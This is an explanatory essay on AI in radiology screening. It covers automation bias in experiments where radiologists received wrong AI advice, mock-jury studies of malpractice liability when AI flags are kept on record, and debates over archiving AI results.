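One Swedish respondent accepted that AI would probably come, but worried about losing knowledge of the "normal breast as background". Radiologists recognise an abnormality partly by how it differs from the thousands of healthy breasts they have seen. *Radiologist burnout* also argues that reading many normal screening images helps radiologists recalibrate and remember normal anatomy, and that they want to be able to teach the next generation what normal looks like.

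For experienced radiologists in the Capital Region, the loss is so far limited. They still read every low-risk mammogram, with one reader instead of two, so as a group they see all the healthy breasts they saw before. Their skills would be at greater risk if AI cleared those women without a human reader.

Møhl reports that trainees in their first years of specialising read only mammograms that the AI has scored as medium- or high-risk, with an experienced radiologist as the other reader. Some senior radiologists fear that trainees won't develop basic visual skills without reading low-risk mammograms too. A British reader raised a related concern in 2020, asking people not to forget to train future readers, because AI cannot assess patients. The Serbian radiologists were more hopeful and thought AI could help train residents where specialists were scarce.

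The Danish trainees still see many normal breasts. The programme recalled only 6.65% of women with medium or high scores, so about 93% of the mammograms in the trainees' group led to no further tests. But the trainees do not see the plainly normal mammograms, so they do not get a realistic sense of how rare cancer is in screening. About one woman in 15 is recalled in the group they learn from, compared with about one in 250 among low-risk women.

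A radiologist who learned only from higher-risk mammograms might recall too many women when she started reading low-risk ones. Or she might trust the low scores too much because she had never seen what kinds of cancer the AI scores as low-risk. The programme gives low-risk mammograms to a single experienced reader, so she would first read them once she was experienced, with no second radiologist reading them too.

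## How wrong AI advice changes radiologists' readings

When a single experienced radiologist reads the mammograms that AI has scored as low-risk, she protects the patient only if she can still recognise a cancer the AI missed. Screening records are poor evidence of how often radiologists do this, because a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI miss can go undetected for years. Experiments in which radiologists read images with some incorrect AI advice provide better evidence.

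### The 2023 mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category presented as the suggestion of an AI system that did not actually exist. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

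| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced radiologist rated two or three correctly, and the average very experienced one rated five or six correctly. When the suggestions were correct, the three experience groups did about equally well. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the supposed AI when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to needless tests in a clinic.

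The table overstates the harm from wrong advice because it compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly without help, right advice raised her accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 45. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always lead to the wrong decision, since categories 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy.

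A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers the comparison sound but warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The AI was fictitious, and the radiologists learned to trust it from ten correct suggestions in a row before it started getting three in ten wrong. They also did not have a full worklist, which could matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with 28 pathology experts, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

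Later experiments have mostly found the same tendency, though not always in experienced readers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of invented breast cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents did almost equally well either way, at 90.7% and 89.3%. The residents read text instead of images, so the experiment tested how they weighed advice but not whether they could see a tumour.

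AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more realistic test, which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues published in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a real AI system, but the researchers had secretly moved 30% of its recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendations first, they followed 36% of the altered ones. The rate was 42% for the least experienced and 30% for the most experienced, but with only two radiologists in each group, that difference could easily reflect individual habits.

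### Missing what the AI missed and accepting what it flagged

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias in simulated flying before radiologists had modern AI. In *Automation*, a 1998 report for NASA, she distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

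Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 screening mammograms, 60 of which show cancer. The AI flags 50 of the cancers, misses the other 10, and flags 500 healthy women.

| Where the AI is wrong | Women | Radiologist without AI | Radiologist with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers it missed (omission) | 10 | Finds 7 | Finds 4 | 3 more missed cancers |
| Healthy women it flagged (commission) | 500 | Recalls 20 | Recalls 45 | 25 more needless recalls |

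Wrong advice changed the radiologist's decision for 28 of 510 women, or about 5.5%. This figure on its own mostly measures the effect of false flags. The three missed cancers are probably more serious, and they are harder to correct, because a consensus meeting can stop a needless recall but never discusses a mammogram that nobody flagged.

This example's detection rates for cancers the AI missed come from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed them again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

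False flags had the opposite effect to the one in the example. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, the median reader correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. One possible explanation is that the software marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so some flags may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but two did with AI. A score of 35 might well reassure a reader who was already worried about a spot.

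The readers may also have simply recalled fewer women in the second round, whatever the AI showed. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. All ten read without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed.

In another experiment, false AI findings did mislead the least experienced radiologists. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. Ten scans had false AI findings. The three least experienced readers rated those spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times with AI, compared with nine times without it. The three most experienced readers rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings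 both with and without AI.

With the same AI, the beginners found 100% of real aneurysms, up from 69% without it, so they should not have been told to ignore it. Many of the nine readers worried little about aneurysms the software might miss because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned it to catch nearly all of them. That assumption makes readers more likely to miss an aneurysm when the software does.

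### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can show whether a reader looked at a cancer before missing it. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second when the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 without AI. Looks were also about 0.02 seconds shorter on some of the mammograms with wrong advice. The researchers' conference abstract reports this for mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, whereas the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports it for cancers that the AI missed.

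Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explain why readers missed the cancers. That seems too strong, because gaze changed by only 4–6% while the detection rate fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at many of the cancers and decided they were harmless.

AI can also make a search more efficient. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI were more accurate and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The study had 12 radiologists, and their reading time did not clearly change (RSNA, 2025). Looking less at the rest of the breast could lead radiologists to miss a cancer in an area the AI left unmarked. But AI does not always narrow the search. In a small chest X-ray study, *Eye tracking as a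 tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, AI marks made radiologists read more slowly and look at more of the lungs.

### Explanations and reading order

In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong AI advice about half as often when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI (17.8%, down from 36.1%). The heatmaps may not explain the whole drop, because the radiologists always read with them last, after two earlier rounds, and could have become more practised or more suspicious by then.

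The researchers created errors by changing the AI's recommendation, which may also have made the heatmaps seem unusually helpful. A heatmap based on the AI's original analysis might not have matched the altered category, whereas the heatmap for a real AI error comes from the same faulty analysis and could look convincing. Pesapane himself warns in his teaching article that a heatmap shows where the AI looked but not why it reached its answer, and can make a wrong assessment more persuasive.

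He also advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's result, calling this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. His experiment gives that advice little support. When radiologists read first, they changed a correct reading to match the AI's wrong recommendation in 33.9% of the altered cases, close to the 36.1% who followed it when they saw it first. The two figures do not measure exactly the same thing, but a strong protective effect should have produced a bigger gap.

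An older experiment did find that reading order mattered. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's results. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI.

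Committing to a reading first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, it raised their accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. If those differences are real, committing first improves average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold is very rough because there were so few radiologists. It also weights all errors equally, so committing first could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if it prevented the most harmful errors.

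Reading the images before seeing the AI's advice didn't noticeably slow the veterinary radiologists, but it may add time on larger scans. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 analysis of research on lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that checking AI marks after a first reading adds about 78 seconds per scan, while showing them from the start saves about 11 seconds. Both differences could be due to chance.

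A rule about reading order also does little if the AI has already revealed part of its answer, as the risk scores in MASAI's worklist did. Whatever its effect on accuracy or on jurors, a recorded first reading is useful because it shows whether the AI changed the radiologist's mind.

### When radiologists distrust the machine more than a colleague

Radiologists sometimes defer less to AI than to other radiologists. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women's mammograms. For each woman, the first reading came from either AI or another radiologist, chosen at random. The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from AI. Telling second readers the source of the first reading raised the correction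 rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

This extra scrutiny mostly removed false alarms. Across human and AI first readings combined, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

The AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise than a colleague's. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. They had also read a summary of the AI's common failures first. The experiment is still good evidence that radiologists can treat AI sceptically when they know its weaknesses, though one investigator works for the company that makes the AI.

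Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, but they may also have checked them less carefully, particularly since the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality figures would not reveal every wrong diagnosis.

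Some of those radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they saw very different patients, the software's accuracy cannot explain that range. Their skill, trust in the AI, fear of missing a clot and sense of responsibility could all have contributed, but the records don't show how much each did.

### Trust or a weaker sense of responsibility

A radiologist who follows wrong AI advice may feel less responsible for the result because the decision seems shared. But she may also have good reason to think the AI is more likely to be right than she is.

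Suppose a beginner answers 70% of yes-or-no questions about scans correctly, an expert answers 95% correctly, and both know that the AI is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the AI will be right in 79% of its disagreements with the beginner but only 32% of its disagreements with the expert. When they disagree with the AI, the beginner should therefore usually accept its answer and the expert should usually keep their own, even if both feel equally responsible for the patient. Inexperienced readers deferred to the AI more in several of these experiments, but this is poor evidence that they care less about being right.

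Readers who had reasonably learned from ordinary screening to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring would have done badly in Taib and colleagues' test. In the example of 10,000 women, the AI leaves 9,450 unflagged and ten of them have cancer, a false omission rate of about 0.1%. In the test, 14 of the 20 women with negative AI results had cancer.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

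Following the AI can even reflect a stronger sense of responsibility, or at least more fear of liability. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for medicolegal reasons even if they doubted it. If this behaviour were counted as automation bias, it would look like passive acceptance, even though the radiologist had examined the scan and disagreed with the AI. Fear of liability can explain why a radiologist accepts a false flag, but not why she overlooks a cancer that the AI missed.

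To separate these motives, a study would need at least four measurements for each radiologist:

- Her accuracy on similar images without AI.
- How accurate she believes the AI is, and how accurate she believes she is.
- How responsible she feels for each decision, recorded before she learns whether it was right.
- How often she overlooks what the AI missed and how often she accepts its false flags, counted separately.

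To test whether feeling responsible makes radiologists defer less to AI, researchers would need to vary responsibility and trust in the AI independently. For example, they could tell half of the radiologists that they would have to explain their decisions to colleagues, and separately tell half that the AI was highly accurate. If the radiologists who expected to explain their decisions deferred less, but their opinion of the AI stayed the same, that would be good evidence that responsibility affects deference.

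None of the radiology experiments described here measured how responsible participants felt. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that residents who had identified the right BI-RADS category still followed the AI to the wrong next step in 19.4% of such cases, and called this a "delegation of responsibility". But the researchers asked the residents only how confident they were in the AI's estimates. They acknowledge that a resident might also have ordered a biopsy because she was afraid of missing a cancer.

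In another 2026 experiment, residents explained why they had changed their readings after seeing AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that some residents changed a category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Responsibility was not among the reasons given. Looking again at an overlooked spot is a good use of AI, so researchers should not count every change of mind as deference.

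Researchers also need to be sure that the AI was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested 51 high-school students on knee X-rays and scored their answers in two ways. AI raised the students' accuracy by about five percentage points when their answers were scored against the labels in a public database. A panel of radiologists then judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate, and the gain on the other 27 was about two points, which could have been due to chance. Whether the students seemed to rely too much on the AI depended on how the researchers treated the indeterminate images. The same problem would arise with any readers, including radiologists, whose "error" is a one-category disagreement on a doubtful image.

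### Whether accountability reduces automation bias

Skitka's 1998 report measured both trust and responsibility, but in students. In one experiment, 39 students used an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong instructions during a simulated flight. Those who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for errors of omission and 0.66 for errors of commission (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.59 for commission. These correlations are too similar to show which belief mattered more. The students also reported their beliefs only after the task, when they may have been explaining their own behaviour.

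In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that radiologists may have less reason to check the AI if their hospital makes them justify their reporting times but rarely their diagnoses.

The finding was less clear in professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whatever the researchers had told them. This does not prove that feeling accountable made them check their instruments more often, because careful pilots may do both. But it is a reason to distinguish felt responsibility from imposed accountability. Radiologists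 resemble the pilots more than the students, since they already sign their reports and know they may have to answer for them.

Another reason for caution in applying the aviation research to radiology is that the AI's errors can be harder to confirm. Skitka told the students that their gauges were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could tell that the aid was wrong. A radiologist can check the AI only against an image that may be ambiguous, and feeling more responsible will not help her see a cancer that is too faint to make out. Accountability should therefore help most with errors she could catch by looking more carefully.

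Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help to reduce automation bias. His experiment did not test this, and no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some radiologists to be more accountable for their accuracy and measured whether they followed wrong AI advice less often. The closest one varied whether the AI's results stayed on file. A proper test would have to count both missed cancers and needless recalls, because a radiologist who expects more blame for a missed cancer might check unmarked images more carefully but also accept more of the AI's false flags.

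## AI flags kept on record, mock juries and defensive reading

A radiologist who misses a cancer may have good reason to expect more blame if AI had flagged it. If the flag stays in the patient's record, the patient's lawyer can show a jury that the software detected a cancer the radiologist missed. Few such cases have reached a court. Most of the evidence on how a jury might react comes from one group at Brown University, which has also tested whether radiologists read images differently when they believe the AI's results will stay on file.

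### How mock jurors judged a missed bleed and a missed cancer

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge one of two invented malpractice cases. In one, read by 652 participants, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, read by 682, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Bernstein explained in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the participants were "everyday people", not radiologists.

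The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Anyone who answered "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants read about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
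|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and has a false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and has a false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When AI had found the abnormality, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher than without AI in the bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case. When AI had also missed it, this helped the radiologist's defence much less, if at all, since the small differences from the cases without AI could be due to chance.

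AI could still reduce the number of lawsuits that radiologists lose, because it should help them miss fewer bleeds. Suppose a group of radiologists would miss 100 bleeds without AI, every patient sues, and real juries decide as these participants did. The radiologists would lose about 56 cases. With AI, they could miss 77 bleeds and still lose about 56 cases, even if the software had flagged all 77, so they would lose fewer cases if AI prevented more than 23 of the 100 misses (or more than 17 for lung cancer). The real threshold may be higher, because a flag in the record could persuade more patients to sue.

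When participants were told how often the AI was wrong, the share siding with the patient against a radiologist who had missed a flagged brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, slightly below the share without AI. In the cancer case, the two reductions were only 5.6 and 7.1 points. With about 136 people reading each version, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggested that participants may have thought differently about the two diseases and how badly each patient was harmed.

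Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that learning its error rates corrects this assumption. Participants could also have reasoned, more simply, that a radiologist who knows half the flags are false has reason to doubt any one of them.

As in any mock-jury study, the differences between versions are more reliable than the percentages. In a real case, the patient would also have to prove that the mistake caused the injury. The participants were lay Americans, so the results are weak evidence about England, where judges normally decide negligence claims without a jury.

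An earlier American experiment was more encouraging for doctors who follow AI. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes how legal researchers asked 2,000 adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who accept advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think. The experiment tested treatment decisions rather than missed findings on scans. But if both results hold in court, a radiologist worried about being sued has a reason to agree with the AI.

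### What the error rates mean

Suppose software checks 1,000 head CTs, 50 of which show a bleed. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90% of the scans with a bleed, and its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flags, 95 are wrong, a false discovery rate of 68%. Of the 860 unflagged scans, five show a bleed, a false omission rate of 0.6%.

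A radiologist who correctly dismissed all 95 false flags but also wrongly dismissed one of the 45 correct ones would have been right about 95 of the 96 flags she dismissed. But only the patient with the missed bleed has a reason to sue, so the jury would hear only about the mistake. Telling jurors the false discovery rate gives them some of the missing context.

Both rates depend on how common bleeds are. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had a bleed, the same software would have a false discovery rate of 50% and a false omission rate of 1.2%, very close to the figures in the mock-jury study. The rates presented in court should therefore come from patients like the one who is suing.

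The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft, would have AI suppliers declare sensitivity and specificity with every result. That is useful, but neither figure shows how likely a flag is to be correct. A juror told that the software was 90% sensitive and 90% specific might think a flag was 90% likely to be right, but if about 5% of scans had the abnormality, the likelihood would be 32%.

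A low false omission rate can also make software look better than it is. In breast screening, where about six women in 1,000 have cancer, software that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 0.6%. Some participants in the mock-jury study may have reasoned that if software that seemed so reliable missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see. To judge that, they would also have needed to know what share of all bleeds the software misses.

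Neither rate describes the patient's own scan. Missing a large, obvious bleed can be negligent even if most of the software's flags are false.

### Reading once or twice

The Brown group next worked with researchers from Penn State and Seton Hall University to test whether the order of the radiologist's work affects blame. *Nature Health* published the study in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the study's invented case, in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a head CT. AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

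Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had not met the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without AI and then again with the AI's result, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) decided against the radiologist. That is close to the 56.3% who decided against a radiologist who did not use AI in the earlier study, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the extra blame for missing a flagged bleed.

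The two versions differed in how many times the radiologist read the scan and in whether the first reading was independent of AI. Participants may have valued the independent judgement, or they may have thought that a radiologist who looks twice is trying harder. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the flag visible both times, would have helped separate these explanations.

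Reading twice might protect radiologists from lawsuits without making patients much safer. In both versions of the case, the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same injury. The experiments on reading order gave mixed results on whether reading first improves accuracy. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and legal liability that each practice has to settle for itself.

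The trade-off is especially difficult for brain bleeds, because minutes can matter and much of the AI is for triage. A scan's place at the top of the worklist reveals the flag before the first reading, much as the risk scores did in MASAI. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' draft, the AI's analysis would also be ready before a human starts reading, preferably with marks that can be switched on and off. A department could then at least hide the location of the suspected bleed until the radiologist had recorded her own view.

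Brian Sheppard, a Seton Hall law professor and one of the study's authors, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the research could help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product or settle a claim. Most malpractice cases end in a settlement outside the public record, so expectations about juries can affect many patients whose cases never go to trial.

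### Whether radiologists follow AI more when its results stay on file

Several years before the mock-jury studies, the Brown group tested how radiologists respond to a permanent record. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan.

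The first session had no AI. In the other three, an experimenter read out a result of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from AI but that one of the researchers had chosen. The researchers made twelve results wrong on purpose, labelling four X-rays with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal". In one session they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. In the last session the radiologists again believed that the results would stay on file, but they also saw a box around any area the AI supposedly found suspicious.

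The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth did not fully believe the cover story and had not noticed the instructions about keeping or deleting the results. Their error rates on the 12 X-rays were:

| Session | Cancers missed when AI said "normal" | Needless CT scans recommended when AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same X-rays) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
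| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong advice caused most of the increase in errors, and keeping it on record added a little more. Needless CT recommendations rose by 29 percentage points when the radiologists heard wrong results that they expected the researchers to delete, and by another 5.5 points when they expected the results to stay on file. The second increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but it amounts to only about two of the 40 decisions that five radiologists made in each session of eight X-rays.

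Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists see agreeing with the AI as legally safer when its results are kept on file. That could explain why they accepted more false flags, but not why they might miss more cancers. The miss rate was 6.3 points higher when the results were kept, a slightly larger increase than for false flags. With only 20 decisions per session, the increase in misses could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). If it was real, keeping the results made radiologists follow the AI more in general, which looks less like a specific fear of lawsuits.

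The boxes were associated with fewer missed cancers, even though the AI drew no boxes on the X-rays it called normal. The researchers suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

The researchers acknowledge that the radiologists knew no patient could sue them. A permanent record might have a much larger effect when radiologists face real consequences. The experiment is a reason to study the question in hospitals, but it is weak evidence that deleting AI results would make radiologists noticeably more accurate.

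### Extra tests, recalls and explanations

Bernstein and Baird both expect AI to lead to more defensive practice. Bernstein worries that doctors will order more follow-up scans, raising costs and making patients anxious (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Baird described the radiologist's position to Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." These are informed predictions, but mock jurors' verdicts do not show what radiologists do.

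To show that radiologists are practicing defensively, researchers would have to show that flags lead to extra tests and that radiologists order those tests for legal reasons. The brain aneurysm experiment comes closest, because the least experienced readers recommended more follow-up scans with AI and two participants gave medicolegal reasons for following up findings they doubted. But that evidence comes from a few people reading 20 scans in a study.

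Evidence from everyday work usually shows extra effort but not the motive for it. The Glasgow radiologist who asked a colleague to check X-rays that AI had marked may have been worried about the patients rather than legal risk. The British radiologist who complained about explaining the stroke software's mistakes in reports was certainly keeping a record of dismissed AI findings. Such a note could protect the radiologist in a dispute, but it also helps the treating doctor understand why the AI's result and the report disagree.

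*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of American breast radiologists in which over 52% of respondents named fear of lawsuits as a source of stress. This makes some defensive behaviour plausible, though it does not show how they respond to AI. In the column *Accuracy*, the radiologist Eric Postal (2026) argues that such behaviour changes with the surroundings. He imagines a radiologist who moves from the Manhattan area to a place where patients rarely sue, and predicts that the radiologist's reports would eventually contain less "defensive hedging". Postal was not writing about AI, and he offers experience and anecdote, not data.

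Records from working hospitals show that radiologists often reject AI findings. In the Stockholm screening trial, panels recalled only 5% of women whom AI alone had flagged, and the hospital's recall rate fell after it replaced one reader with AI. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays, found that AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who used it. If the radiologists added no findings of their own, they rejected about 40% of the AI's. The study lists needless CT scans as a risk of false findings.

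These results count against the idea that radiologists routinely follow flags to protect themselves. They do not rule out a smaller effect, such as one extra scan for every 20 flags. Swedish radiologists also work under a different legal system, so their recall rates are a poor guide to how fear of a jury would affect radiologists in the United States.

It can also be hard to tell a defensive test from a careful one. In the example of 1,000 head CTs, about one flagged patient in three has a bleed. If a radiologist sees nothing on a flagged scan but is unsure, a repeat scan may be good medicine. The same test is defensive if she has looked carefully, is confident the flag is false, and orders it only to avoid blame later. If she did that for one in five of the false flags, 19 patients in every 1,000 would have a scan she thought unnecessary.

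A useful study would compare similar hospitals that use the same software but differ in whether they keep its results permanently. If radiologists at those that do ordered more follow-up scans without finding more disease, that would be good evidence of defensive practice. Asking them why they ordered each scan would help, although some might not admit that fear of a lawsuit influenced them.

### The Ohio mammogram case

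A court dealt with machine readings of mammograms long before current AI. According to AuntMinnie (2005), the plaintiffs in *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital* accused radiologists in Ohio of overlooking a breast cancer. For the trial, an expert witness for the radiologists ran the mammogram through computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks possible cancers. The software did not mark the cancerous area. The jury found that the plaintiffs had not proved negligence, though nobody knows how much the CAD result influenced the verdict.

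In March 2004 an Ohio appeals court ruled that neither the CAD analysis nor the expert's explanation of it was hearsay, which gave lawyers a precedent for using such software in court. The software had missed the cancer, which helped the defence, so the case does not show how a jury would treat a radiologist who had dismissed a correct mark. In the mock-jury study, an AI miss did not clearly help the radiologist unless participants also learned the false omission rate.

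The Ohio case also shows that deleting the AI's results may not keep AI out of court, since either side can run software on the images again. If the manufacturer has changed the software since the original reading, the rerun may give a different result from the one the radiologist saw. A defence lawyer could then have trouble proving that the original software had missed the cancer too.

Bettelheim reports that experts still see few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. The Alabama case over heart-screening software depended on the developer's licence agreement, so it offers little guidance on the liability of a radiologist who overrules a flag. Until courts decide more cases, lawyers advising American radiologists must rely mainly on general malpractice law and studies of mock jurors.

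### Whether to keep the AI's results

In 2005, radiologists and lawyers were already divided over whether to save CAD marks. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified as an expert in malpractice cases, told a conference in Berlin that hospitals should keep them. He argued that a saved record might show that the software had marked a different area from the one where the cancer appeared, and that if the record was missing, the radiologist might seem to be hiding something. Lawyers call the destruction of evidence spoliation, and it tends to make a bad impression on a jury.

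Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote often about malpractice, saw more danger in keeping the marks. He expected a jury to assume a radiologist had erred if CAD had marked the place where a cancer later developed. The lawyer Thomas Greeson added that the software could mark a spot on one run and not on the next, so a saved mark might be a fluke. Both thought the radiologist should record the use of CAD in the signed report but had no obligation to keep the marks.

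Most radiologists seem to have done what Berlin suggested. *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (Ridley, 2015) describes a 2013 survey of 47 mammography specialists, in which 72% rarely or never archived CAD results and 23% generally did. In the same survey, 81% said they worried that archived results might lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. The sample was small and the software is now old, but the survey suggests that many specialists who used CAD preferred to leave no record of it.

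Eliot Siegel and Jonathan Mezrich, who ran the survey, argued for keeping the marks. Berlin had compared CAD to an informal chat with a colleague, which nobody keeps on record. Siegel and Mezrich replied that radiologists charged for CAD, so it was closer to a formal second opinion, which few doctors would feel comfortable throwing away. They added that saved marks could help whoever read the patient's next mammogram. They recommended saving the version of the software with the marks, which would help answer the objection that a later rerun might give a different result.

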